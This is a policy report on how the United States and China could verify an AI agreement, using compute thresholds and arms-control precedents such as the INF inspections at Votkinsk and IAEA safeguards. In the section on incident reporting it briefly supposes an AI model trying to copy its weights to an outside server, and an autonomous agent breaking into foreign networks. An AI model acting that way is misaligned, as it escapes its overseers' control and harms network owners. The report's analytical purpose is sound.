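# Mutual visibility and mutual vulnerability in verifying an international AI agreement

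## What the two conditions mean and where American–Chinese talks stand

Verifying an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) means checking whether the states that promised to limit the technology are doing so. The United States and China matter most because they lead the field and each treats the other as its main rival. They have no agreement to limit AI. Researchers have begun to work out how each could check the other's compliance with one, because without such checks each would have a reason to suspect the other and to cheat early.

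Suppose the United States and China agreed to ban any undeclared training run (the long computation that produces or improves an AI model) above a set amount of computing. Each government would need to be able to tell whether the other was keeping the ban.

*Mutual visibility* means that each party can observe enough of the other's AI activity to judge whether the other is keeping the agreement. For example, American inspectors might count the chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia against a list China provided beforehand, and Chinese inspectors might do the same in Texas.

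*Mutual vulnerability* means that each party can impose a loss the other cannot prevent, here chiefly by stopping or destroying the other's AI computing. For example, if China starts a forbidden run, the United States can shut down the data centre running it without China's consent, and China can do the same to American sites.

Two states can have one condition without the other. If they have only visibility, a government that catches its rival cheating can protest, impose sanctions or restart its own large training runs, but all of these take time to have an effect. If they have only vulnerability, a government can strike its rival but does not know when to, so it may fail to respond to a real violation or act on a false alarm.

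The word "vulnerability" can be confusing, because people also use it for what this report calls *exposure cost*. This is the harm a party risks because an inspection also reveals secrets or weaknesses. For example, an inspector counting chips in a data centre may notice how the operator wires them together, which would help a competitor, or where the cooling plant stands, which would help a saboteur. Designers of an agreement want the exposure cost to be as low as possible, but where a proposal includes the ability of each side to stop the other, they want that ability to be real and roughly equal.

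More intrusive inspections don't make a deal more stable just by exposing more of each side's secrets. Arguing that they do confuses this exposure with the kind of vulnerability that restrains a government. A threat restrains a government only while the other side holds it in reserve, but a stolen secret is a loss that has already happened and that good behaviour cannot undo. The two do overlap where inspections reveal how to stop a site. An inspector's sketch of the cooling plant, for example, exposes information about the host's site and also makes it easier for the inspector's government to stop the site later.

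### Chips, data centres and models

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called *model weights*. During training, the program processes enormous quantities of text, images or other data, and the training software adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to bring the next outputs closer to the target. Training the largest models takes weeks or months. Running the finished model to answer requests or do work is called *inference*. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without repeating the training.

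Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and specialised AI chips do this quickly because they perform many multiplications at once. Since chips differ in speed, analysts measure their total computing power, or *compute*, in *H100-equivalents*. One unit is the computing power of a single H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. This measure is rough because memory and the connections between chips also matter. A data centre houses the chips and supplies the electricity, the cooling and the fast network that lets thousands of them work on one model.

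Compute is the natural thing to inspect because algorithms and model weights are so hard to see. One engineer can carry a better training method in their head. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on an ordinary disk. Ten thousand H100s are harder to hide. Nvidia rates the chip at up to 700 watts, so together they can draw seven megawatts, not counting cooling. A site like that needs a grid connection or its own generators, and it has to get rid of the heat. Companies also had to manufacture, sell and ship the chips.

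This has limits. A satellite can show that a building could hold a great deal of computing, but not what the computers do, and the same chips can train a forbidden model one day and answer customers' questions the next. Training methods also improve, so a fixed amount of compute produces a better model each year, and a threshold set today will gradually allow more capable models. Countries can also use compute abroad, which an agreement that counted only chips inside each country's borders would miss. The US Commerce Department's restrictions of 16 November 2026 also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power, according to the Reuters report *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* in The Straits Times.

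### How much computing a run takes

The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it performs. Specialists write this as FLOP, for floating-point operations, each of them one addition or multiplication of numbers that can have fractional parts. The total follows from four quantities:

operations = chips × speed × share of speed achieved × time

Speed is the most operations per second that one chip can do. No large run reaches that speed, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. Large runs commonly reach a third to a half of it. Time is in seconds.

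Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 H100s for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Each chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit number format that developers often use for training, and the company achieves 40% of that. The run takes 10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶, or about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations. If the agreement sets the threshold at 10²⁶, the company can legally do this run without declaring it. It would have to declare the run if it used 30,000 chips for the same period, or kept the original 10,000 running for about 290 days.

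An inspector can check two of the four quantities directly, by counting the chips and reading their speed in the manufacturer's specification. The other two, the share of that speed achieved and the running time, depend on what the operator does when no inspector is there. The cautious course is to assume that the chips run constantly at 100% of their rated speed. In that case, 10,000 hidden H100s would need about 116 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, so a search that found the site within three months would be in time. However, the H100 is about twice as fast in an 8-bit format, and a cheat who can train in that format would need only about 58 days. An agreement would have to specify how operations in different formats count.

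This calculation gives part of the *breakout time*, which is the time a party needs after it starts cheating to gain the advantage the agreement exists to prevent. The rest depends on how long the party needs to prepare the run and then put the new model to use.

### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

*Monitoring* is collecting information about what a party does. *Verification* is using that information to judge whether the party complies. *Enforcement* is how the other side responds to a violation. For example, China would be monitoring if one of its satellites photographed a new electrical substation beside a warehouse in Nevada. Verification would follow if Chinese analysts found that the warehouse was missing from the American list of sites, asked for a visit and determined whether the building held forbidden computing. If it did, enforcement might mean imposing sanctions, leaving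 the agreement or, where the deal rests on mutual vulnerability, stopping the site from operating.

Each stage can fail while the others work. A government may collect excellent pictures and still be unable to reach a verdict because the treaty is vague about what it forbids. It may also reach a verdict but have no response that matters to the other side.

Verification normally starts from a *declaration*, a party's formal statement of its chips, sites and training runs, which the other party then checks. AI chips that a party holds but has not declared are *undeclared compute*. A state can look for them with its *national technical means*, its own satellites and other remote sensors, which don't require the other side's cooperation. Inspecting the inside of a building does, and arms control inspectors have long worked under *managed access*, inspection within agreed limits that protect secrets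 unrelated to compliance. Unlike missiles, computing hardware can also provide *attestation*, a cryptographically signed report of what it is or what it has run. The signature makes a forged or altered report detectable, unless the cheating party has obtained the signing key or tampered with the hardware.

### The official talks of 2026

American and Chinese officials have not discussed any of these verification mechanisms in public. Their AI talks this year grew out of trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the September talks as part of consultations on economic and trade issues. The two countries' trade negotiators, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng, led them. At their meeting in New York, the US proposed a dialogue through which the two countries would notify each other of AI-related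 national security incidents, according to the security-policy magazine War on the Rocks (2026).

President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington followed within days, from 23 to 25 September. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, listed the results as a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House announced the same two items under the name "Super Intelligence Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Neither government said what counts as an incident.

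It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. Early in the month, Bessent said it would happen in Shenzhen, the host city of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, and would cover testing methods and a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Only one outlet, the Taiwanese news site UDN, gave a later date. Its *中美人工智慧對話 登場* put the round on 27 November and described preparations as under way. The caption to a 24 November opinion column, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the dialogue as due that month. In early December, The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, which drew on the South China Morning Post, described the status of both the dialogue and the incident mechanism as unclear.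 It added that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on the subject at the summit. These reports are consistent with either a quiet session on 27 November or a postponement, and no result had become public.

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that he and Xi both thought some minimal limits would be a good thing. When asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* (張, 2026), published by the Hong Kong outlet HK01.

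A day later Bessent announced a more specific understanding on military AI, but he described its scope inconsistently. He told CNBC that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and in the same interview that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", which would leave out many smaller decisions. Xinhua's version was broader and vaguer. In the words quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi spoke of ensuring that "AI remains under human control", with no mention of military operations. The understanding appears in no written statement from the talks, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, a report by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster.

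None of these arrangements includes verification. War on the Rocks noted this about the dialogue and the incident channel, which also lack an enforcement mechanism. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, found that neither side had explained how the military understanding would work. That understanding would be unusually hard to verify in any case, because whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation or simply approved it depends on software and procedure inside a command post, which counting chips would not reveal.

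War on the Rocks classed the September arrangements as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps that reduce secrecy and help rivals talk. An earlier example is the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow, which led to permanent Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in 1987. In 2013 the two governments extended the centres' work to cyber crises. But governments can easily drop such measures, as Russia did in 2023 when it stopped sharing the information about its armed forces that it had agreed to provide under the Vienna Document, a similarly voluntary European agreement.

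An incident channel could give each government a little visibility, but only of what the other chooses to report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, then an agreed threshold for telling the other country, and probably technical staff to run the channel. He thought one likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. If Washington reported that an American agent had broken into a Chinese network, China would still have only Washington's word that the intrusion was an accident. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher whom AFP quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, found it unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was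 under way.

Few people close to the subject expect the talks to lead to arms control soon. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told AFP that an AI arms control treaty was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a panel covered by VOA that the modest results from September may be close to the most the two countries can agree on, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. Senior Chinese figures have also been unenthusiastic about limits. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount", though he would accept restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, wanted the two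 governments to start by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report, according to The Free Press Journal.

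## What arms control inspectors were allowed to see

An inspection system for AI would have precedents in the treaties that limited nuclear and chemical weapons. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who see the exposure that comes with monitoring as an important obstacle to arms control. The treaties' negotiators dealt with this by writing detailed rules about which doors inspectors could open, what they could measure and who held the camera.

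### The INF Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union used satellites and other remote sensors to verify compliance with their first nuclear limits, including the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recounts that they relied on these methods because Soviet leaders feared that inspectors would spy. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed in December 1987, banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and each side let the other's inspectors into its missile bases.

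Each government first declared the number, location and dimensions of its missiles and launchers, then updated the figures every six months. The Soviet Union declared 133 sites and the United States 31, according to the U.S. State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001). Inspectors had 90 days to check these lists on site. After that, each side could make 20 short-notice visits a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five.

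The treaty text, in the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, gave the host one hour after inspectors named a site to stop any missiles from leaving it, and nine hours to get the team there. Up to ten inspectors then had 24 hours to search it. They could patrol the perimeter, and no vehicle large enough to carry a missile could leave until they had checked it.

Inside the site, inspectors could enter any building or vehicle big enough to hold a banned item, but they could only measure smaller ones from outside. They could look at a banned missile and measure it but not open it. At former missile bases, the host had to show that a large covered object was not a missile, for example by lifting part of the cover or letting the inspectors weigh it. Inspectors did not take photographs themselves, but they could ask the host to photograph any object or building they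 still had doubts about. Canisters for legal types of missile stayed closed, though inspectors could measure them and check them for radiation.

### Telling missiles apart at Votkinsk

Closed canisters were a problem for American inspectors at Votkinsk, a Soviet city where a plant had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and was still assembling the legal SS-25. The two missiles had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters and railcars, so the Soviets could have shipped an SS-20 inside an SS-25 canister. But opening every canister would have shown the Americans a great deal about the SS-25, one of the Soviet Union's most modern weapons.

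The negotiators' solution was a permanent inspection post at the factory gate. Each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at one plant in the other's country, day and night, for up to 13 years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. On 2 July 1988 the first 24 Americans began work at Votkinsk and 21 Soviet inspectors arrived in Magna, Utah. Neither team could enter the plant it was watching. The Magna plant had made rocket motors for the banned American Pershing II missile until 1987. The United States was not assembling any legal missile that resembled a banned one, so it offered Magna for the sake of reciprocity.

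American inspectors at Votkinsk checked outgoing traffic in stages. Anything large enough to hold an SS-20 had to leave by a single gate with one road and one railway line, and the plant had to tell the inspectors beforehand whether it contained a missile. The inspectors then weighed and measured the vehicle. If it was too small or too light, it left at once. If it was large enough but the plant had declared no missile, they looked inside. If the plant had declared a missile, they measured the canister from outside and used an X-ray machine called CargoScan to measure the missile's second stage. The length of this stage distinguished the banned SS-20, where it was 2.87 metres, from the legal SS-25, where it was 3.07 metres.

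Eight times a year the Americans could also pick a canister and have its front end opened, with the missile left inside. This would have been a weak check without the X-ray, which could cover every missile. If the plant had shipped 80 missiles in a year and one of them was an SS-20, the Americans would have had a one-in-ten chance of finding it from eight random openings.

At Magna, the Soviet inspectors relied on simpler measurements. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they examined any cargo that the plant declared to be longer than 3.68 metres and wider than 1.02 metres. Both hosts also monitored the inspectors. American escorts confirmed the Soviet measurements, and the American inspectors at Votkinsk lived on about a hectare of land, which they could leave only under escort and with a day's notice.

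Getting the X-ray scanner into use took more than a year and a half. American experts declared it ready in January 1990, but Soviet officials objected to its safety procedures and to the way the Americans would store the magnetic tapes, according to the Federation of American Scientists. On 1 March they refused to let a railcar through the scanner, and the Americans watched the railcar for eight days. On 9 March the Soviets took the railcar away after opening the canister for a visual check, and sent out two more railcars unscanned. The US secretary of state protested to the Soviet foreign minister. Experts from both countries spent five days at the plant working out new procedures, and the scanner was running by the end of the month.

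The Soviet Union had agreed in principle to imaging in 1987, so this dispute was about one machine and how to operate it. Designers of an AI agreement that relies on new monitoring equipment should expect similar disputes. They'll need a fallback until the equipment works, as the Americans had with their tape measures and their right to open eight canisters a year.

### What the INF inspections found

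Official sources disagree on how many INF Treaty inspections took place. When inspections ended in May 2001, US Ambassador Steven Steiner counted 540 by the United States and 311 by the Soviet Union and its successor states, according to International Information Programs' *U.S. Envoy Welcomes Conclusion of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001). The State Department's fact sheet from the same month gives 851 for the United States and 540 for the other side. Steiner's two figures add up to 851, so the fact sheet probably mistakes the total for the American share. An earlier Federation of American Scientists count of 452 American inspections also supports Steiner's figures. That count dates from after the last missiles were destroyed in 1991, when the quota allowed at most 15 short-notice visits a year, so the Americans could hardly have made another 399 by 2001.

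The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under the INF Treaty, with the other side's inspectors present. The one serious accusation of secret cheating came long afterwards. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, the US government stated each year from 2014 that Russia had broken the treaty with a ground-launched cruise missile. The United States withdrew in 2019.

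By 2014, INF inspections had been over for 13 years, and they had only ever covered declared sites, so the American finding had to rest on intelligence. Baker tentatively counts the case as evidence that American monitoring was adequate. But five years of accusations did not persuade Russia to give up the missile, a failure of enforcement that better monitoring would not have fixed.

### START I and New START

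The START I treaty of 1991 extended inspections to long-range missiles and bombers. The Americans stayed at Votkinsk under START I after the INF inspections ended, but Russia never used its own right to a permanent post, according to the Arms Control Association's *Officials Mark End of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001). The negotiators of the next inspection treaty, New START, dropped these posts, reportedly because they were expensive and not very useful (Baker).

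START I also allowed either side, in a crisis, to suspend almost the entire inspection system while it dispersed its forces to protect them from attack. Neither government would accept a limit on how often or for how long it could do this. A government that feared an attack on its data centres might want a similar right in an AI agreement, and inspectors would then be absent when suspicion was highest.

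New START, which took effect in 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers in all, including those not deployed, according to the Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026). Counting missiles is not enough to check a limit on warheads, because one missile can carry several. For START I, negotiators had assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile, but under New START inspectors counted the warheads on the missile they were inspecting.

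To let inspectors count a missile's warheads without seeing their design, the host opened the front end of the missile and laid a soft cover over the objects inside. Inspectors could count the shapes under the cover and compare the total with the number the host had declared for that missile. If the host had declared three warheads and inspectors counted four shapes, it had to explain the fourth. If the host said an object was not nuclear, inspectors could check with a radiation detector.

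Each side could make 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites that held only non-deployed ones. Together they had made 328 when the pandemic stopped the inspections in March 2020. President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023, which also ended the exchange of data, though he promised to respect the warhead limit, according to NDTV's *US And Russia Enter Uncertain Era As Key Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026). When the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, neither country had inspected the other's weapons for almost six years.

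Nothing has replaced New START. Putin had offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year, but Trump called it a "bad deal" and said he wanted a modernised one, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned reports of an informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they discussed a new deal. When the six months were up, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that the two countries were holding no talks and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

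The United States also wants China to join any new agreement. China refuses, on the grounds that its arsenal is much smaller than the American one. It could raise the same objection to a cap on AI computing power while it has less than the United States.

### Nuclear safeguards and the Iraqi programme

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons don't divert material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. These checks, called *safeguards*, are in one respect a closer parallel to AI than the missile treaties are. Uranium, like an AI chip, has legal civilian uses, so inspectors cannot treat its presence as a violation.

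Under agreements that follow from the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries declare their nuclear facilities and keep accounts of the material in them. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) count and weigh containers, measure radiation, send samples to a laboratory and compare the building with its floor plan. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has touched the material. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, an analysis from Uppsala University by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari.

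Inspectors can't test every container thoroughly, so they combine two methods. They take quick, rough measurements of many containers to detect whether someone has taken a lot of material from a few, and they carefully test a random sample to detect whether someone has taken a little from many. For example, if someone has removed material from one container in ten in a large store, a random sample of 22 has a 90% chance of including at least one of the affected containers. An inspector could check the chips in a large data centre in the same way.

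Host countries worried that inspectors would steal industrial secrets. Their officials may accompany inspectors, and other precautions have included using cameras that do not transmit live pictures and checking inspectors' equipment. Baker cites a 1998 report in which the IAEA said that nobody had substantiated any leak of safeguards information since 1970. The agency was describing its own record, but that record covers almost three decades of work near sensitive equipment, including uranium enrichment centrifuges.

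The system was weak outside the declared facilities. In the 1980s Iraq let inspectors visit the nuclear sites it had declared, and they found no diversion of material. Meanwhile it was running a secret weapons programme, some of it in buildings next to the ones they visited. The IAEA learned how far the programme had got only after a US-led coalition defeated Iraq in 1991.

Safeguards specialists call a declaration *correct* if everything it lists is as stated, and *complete* if nothing is missing. Inspectors who check only what is listed can establish that the declaration is correct but not that it is complete. Similarly, China could let American inspectors count every chip in 50 declared data centres, and they could find every number accurate, while a forbidden training run went on in an undeclared one.

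Governments knew about this gap when they negotiated the inspection agreements. Baker cites experts who think the negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find any secret plants, doubted most countries could build them, and considered wider searches politically unacceptable. Libya, Syria and Iran also built secret nuclear facilities under these agreements without the IAEA noticing.

The IAEA's answer was the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement it has offered countries since 1997. A country that adopts it must declare much more, including uranium mines, other buildings on nuclear sites and factories that make centrifuges. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to wipe surfaces anywhere in the country with a cloth, which a laboratory then examines for particles of nuclear material. A government that says it cannot open a particular place must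 try to satisfy the IAEA in another way, for example by giving access to a neighbouring site.

Inspectors used these powers in Iran. Samples from three suspected sites contained particles of processed uranium whose origin the government struggled to explain. Other governments supplied at least some of the leads, and Baker thinks the IAEA needs such tips because its own methods for finding secret plants are less thorough. No country is known to have tried to build a secret plant for producing nuclear fuel or bomb material while under a protocol. This is weak evidence that the protocol works, because few governments are known to have tested it and a well-hidden plant would not have been discovered. The checks are also slow. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating 60 of the 132 countries with protocols for undeclared material or activities.

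### Chemical and biological weapons

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, countries declare any chemical weapons they hold, the factories that made them and civilian plants that handle certain listed chemicals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague has about 100 inspectors. They watched the destruction of the declared weapons, which finished in 2023. Before the pandemic, they also visited about 240 civilian plants a year. They too had trouble with incomplete lists. After Syria declared a stockpile in 2013, inspectors spent years finding gaps in its declaration.

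To remedy this, the convention lets any member demand a *challenge inspection* of any place in another member's territory, declared or not. The accused country has no right to refuse, and the OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote. The host may protect secrets by covering equipment, removing papers, logging off computers or letting inspectors into only a random selection of rooms. It can also wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country before letting them into the site. An AI company could delete many records in that time, but removing ten thousand chips while inspectors watched the exits would be harder.

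No country has ever demanded a challenge inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues explain that governments hold back when the suspected violator has a great power as its patron. This fits Syria, which Russia protected, but the United States has also accused Russia itself of violating the convention and has not requested an inspection. Other risks probably matter too. An accuser may have to reveal how it obtained its information, and it loses credibility if the inspectors find nothing. The accused country can also demand an inspection in return.

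Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose automatic triggers, so that an anomaly in monitoring data leads to an inspection without any government making an accusation. That would require data good enough to keep false alarms rare. The INF and New START inspection quotas are a simpler solution. Since both sides expected a certain number of visits every year, an American team could arrive at a Soviet base without implying that anything was wrong there.

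The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate. Someone can grow a dangerous quantity of germs from a tiny sample, using equipment that vaccine makers also need, so counting stocks or looking for special machinery proves little. The Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme for years after joining. Negotiators worked on an inspection protocol from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected it. American officials argued that inspectors would miss cheating and expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories. An agreement that tried to control AI algorithms or copies of model weights would have much the same problem.

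*Trust but Quantify*, a second Uppsala analysis, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on the intensity of their verification, giving most weight to the number of checks and the depth of access. START I scored 58.69, New START 56.84, the INF Treaty 53.74 and the Biological Weapons Convention 18.82. Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than the rest. The paper found political symmetry more important at the top of the ranking, because Washington and Moscow had equal reason and ability to demand strict checks from each other. The scores measure only the rules on paper, so New START ranks second even though nobody carried out an inspection under it in its last years.

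### What carries over to AI

Baker is cautiously optimistic about AI inspections. He considers likely objections, such as secrecy, cost and the lack of legal precedents, and argues that nuclear inspectors overcame difficulties at least as great. His optimism depends on researchers developing affordable ways to check chips without exposing what is on them, and on governments starting with a limited system that they can expand later. The IAEA, for example, began with research reactors and only later covered whole countries.

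Baker compares the difficulties one at a time, but an AI agreement would face them together. He also accepts that governments are probably less willing to tolerate costly checks for AI than they were for nuclear weapons.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that the chemical inspection rules of 1997 still largely fit, but that AI changes so much within 6 to 24 months that AI inspectors would have to keep revising their rules. They also point out that the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, while the same group of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. This overstates the contrast, because chemical and nuclear inspectors also deal with civilian industry. The harder problem is that a chip looks the same whatever it has computed, whereas an inspector can measure a sample of uranium and tell whether it is fit for a reactor or a bomb.

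| Feature | Does it carry over to chips and data centres? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Regular declarations of items and sites (INF, New START) | Yes | Chips can carry serial numbers, and large groups of them need buildings and power. Operators install new ones constantly, so twice-yearly updates would be too slow. |
| A yearly quota of short-notice visits (INF, New START) | Yes | Inspectors can visit a data centre without accusing anyone. |
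| Random sampling of large stocks (IAEA) | Yes | A few dozen careful checks can reveal widespread false entries among thousands of chips. A handful of missing chips would escape notice. |
| Counting under covers (New START) | Yes, for numbers | An operator can hide the wiring while inspectors count. The count does not show what the chips are computing. |
| Declaring factories as well as stocks (Additional Protocol) | Yes | Few companies make advanced chips, so inspectors could compare output with declared holdings. Many of the factories are in Taiwan, which would have to cooperate. |
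| Permanent posts at the gate (INF, START I) | Only at chip factories | Inspectors could count chips as they leave a factory. At a data centre, models and data come and go by cable. |
| Seals and cameras between visits (IAEA) | Partly | They can show whether anyone has moved or replaced a chip but not what software it ran. Frequent repairs would mean breaking many seals. |
| Searching only large spaces (INF) | Mostly no | An SS-20 was more than 14 metres long, but a person can carry an AI chip in one hand. |
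| One measurement that separates legal from banned (INF) | No | The same chip can do permitted and forbidden work. |
| Wiping surfaces for traces (Additional Protocol) | No | Computing leaves no particles behind. The heat stops soon after the run does, and an operator can delete the logs. |
| Access to undeclared sites (Additional Protocol, chemical convention) | Yes in law, uncertain in practice | Large numbers of chips are hard to remove quickly. Inspectors still need a lead, and a government has to be willing to act on it. |

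## What each side would have to show for each kind of promise

The American inspectors at Votkinsk only had to find out whether a canister held a banned missile, which they could do with one measurement. A promise "not to race towards dangerous AI" contains nothing an inspector can measure, so designers of an AI agreement have to break each promise down into *claims*, statements of fact that the other side can check, such as "this building holds 20,000 H100s" or "nobody ran more than 10²⁶ operations here in March".

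Negotiators sometimes drop a promise once they work out what each side would have to show to verify it. According to War on the Rocks, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year in early 1963 to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but the inspections would also have given each side a chance to spy. The treaty the two governments signed later that year left out underground tests, the category that needed intrusive checks. AI negotiators may make similar cuts. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that states are much more likely to agree on rules they can reliably verify.

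### Five promises

The table lists five promises that the United States and China could make, starting with the least intrusive.

| Promise | What someone must observe | Who has the information | What the other side must see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report serious AI incidents | Whether an incident happened and whether the government reported it | The laboratory or cloud provider whose system was involved, and any outside victim | A notice giving the time, the system and the damage, with logs if the cause is in dispute |
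| Declare training runs above a threshold | The size of every large run, including any that nobody declared | Laboratories (training logs), cloud providers (who used which chips, and for how long), chip makers (sales), governments (chip registers and intelligence) | A list of sites, chips and runs, and records showing that the chips did no other large run |
| Cap the size of runs | The total for each run while it is under way, and any earlier training of the same model | The same organisations, but above all the laboratory | All of the above, plus the model's training history |
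| Pause frontier training but continue inference | What kind of work every large group of chips is doing, at all times | Data centre operators, cloud providers and laboratories | Evidence that the chips only run finished models and that nobody is changing the weights |
| Ban certain research | What researchers are working on and which methods they use | The researchers and their employers | Training code, employment records and the researchers themselves, in interviews |

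A promise to report AI incidents is easy to make but gives little assurance, because the other government can check only some reports against its own evidence. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network, the victim might find the intrusion in its logs whether or not Washington reported it. But if a model inside an American laboratory tried to copy its weights to an outside server and engineers stopped it, China would have no way of knowing.

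Declaring training runs is more demanding because each government also has to account for the chips it says were used for something else. War on the Rocks treats such a deal as an exchange of warnings, in which both countries keep developing AI but can no longer surprise each other. That could suit two governments that both expect any lead to be temporary, but a government that expected its lead to bring a lasting advantage would have no reason to accept.

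Under a cap, inspectors also need to know which weights a training run started from. A company limited to 10²⁶ operations could stop at 9 × 10²⁵, save the weights and start a "new" run from them. The agreement has to state whether successive runs on one model count together toward the cap. If they do, the company has to show the model's whole training history.

A cap can also apply to how companies divide their computing. Rodriguez and Cox, writing up an interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, give the example of requiring companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and 20% for research and development. Verifying this would be about as intrusive as verifying a pause, even though it sounds milder, because inspectors would have to classify the work of every chip.

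A pause would be easiest to verify if the chips were switched off, because a data centre without power cannot train anything. But that would also end every service that runs on those chips. If inference continues, inspectors have to distinguish it from training, and the two overlap. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a model makes many attempts at a task, and the training software then adjusts the model's weights according to the results. Much of the computing goes into the attempts, which are themselves inference.

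On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing automated AI development, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*.

### A ban on undeclared runs, claim by claim

The running example, a ban on undeclared training runs above 10²⁶ operations, is a version of the second promise in the table. War on the Rocks describes a similar arrangement, in which national laws would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A technical secretariat run by both governments would compare reports from these records with chip inventories, and ask for managed access if they did not match. The governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what happens after one.

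China would need evidence for five claims about the United States, and the United States would need the same about China:

1. The American list of sites is complete, down to some minimum size, and includes chips that American companies use abroad.
2. Each site on the list holds the chips that the list gives for it.
3. Each declared run took place where and when the Americans said, and was about as large as they said.
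4. The chips on the list did no other run above the threshold.
5. Nobody split a run above the threshold among several sites, companies or countries so that each part looked legal.

Inspectors could visit a listed site to check its chips, and use the company's records to check the size of a declared run. The other claims are harder to check because inspectors would have to establish that something does not exist or did not happen.

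Suppose an American company has 50,000 H100s in one declared data centre and reports on a 100-day period. It declares one run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, and Chinese inspectors confirm the figure. If the chips ran at 40% of their full 16-bit speed, the run took about 69 days. In the remaining 31 days, the chips could have done another 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations at full speed, which is enough for a second run above the threshold. The company may have used them to answer customers' questions during those days, but it has to show that it did.

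If a developer splits a run across chips rented from three cloud providers and does 4 × 10²⁵ operations with each, every provider can truthfully report that it hosted nothing above the threshold. Someone has to add up the three figures, so the providers must disclose who their customers are and report work below the threshold. The records therefore have to cover many more runs than the ban does.

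To check all five claims, monitors might ask how a site's chips are connected, how busy they are, what traffic crosses the network and what the training job consists of. War on the Rocks points out that the answers could also reveal how fast a country can mobilise its computing, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work.

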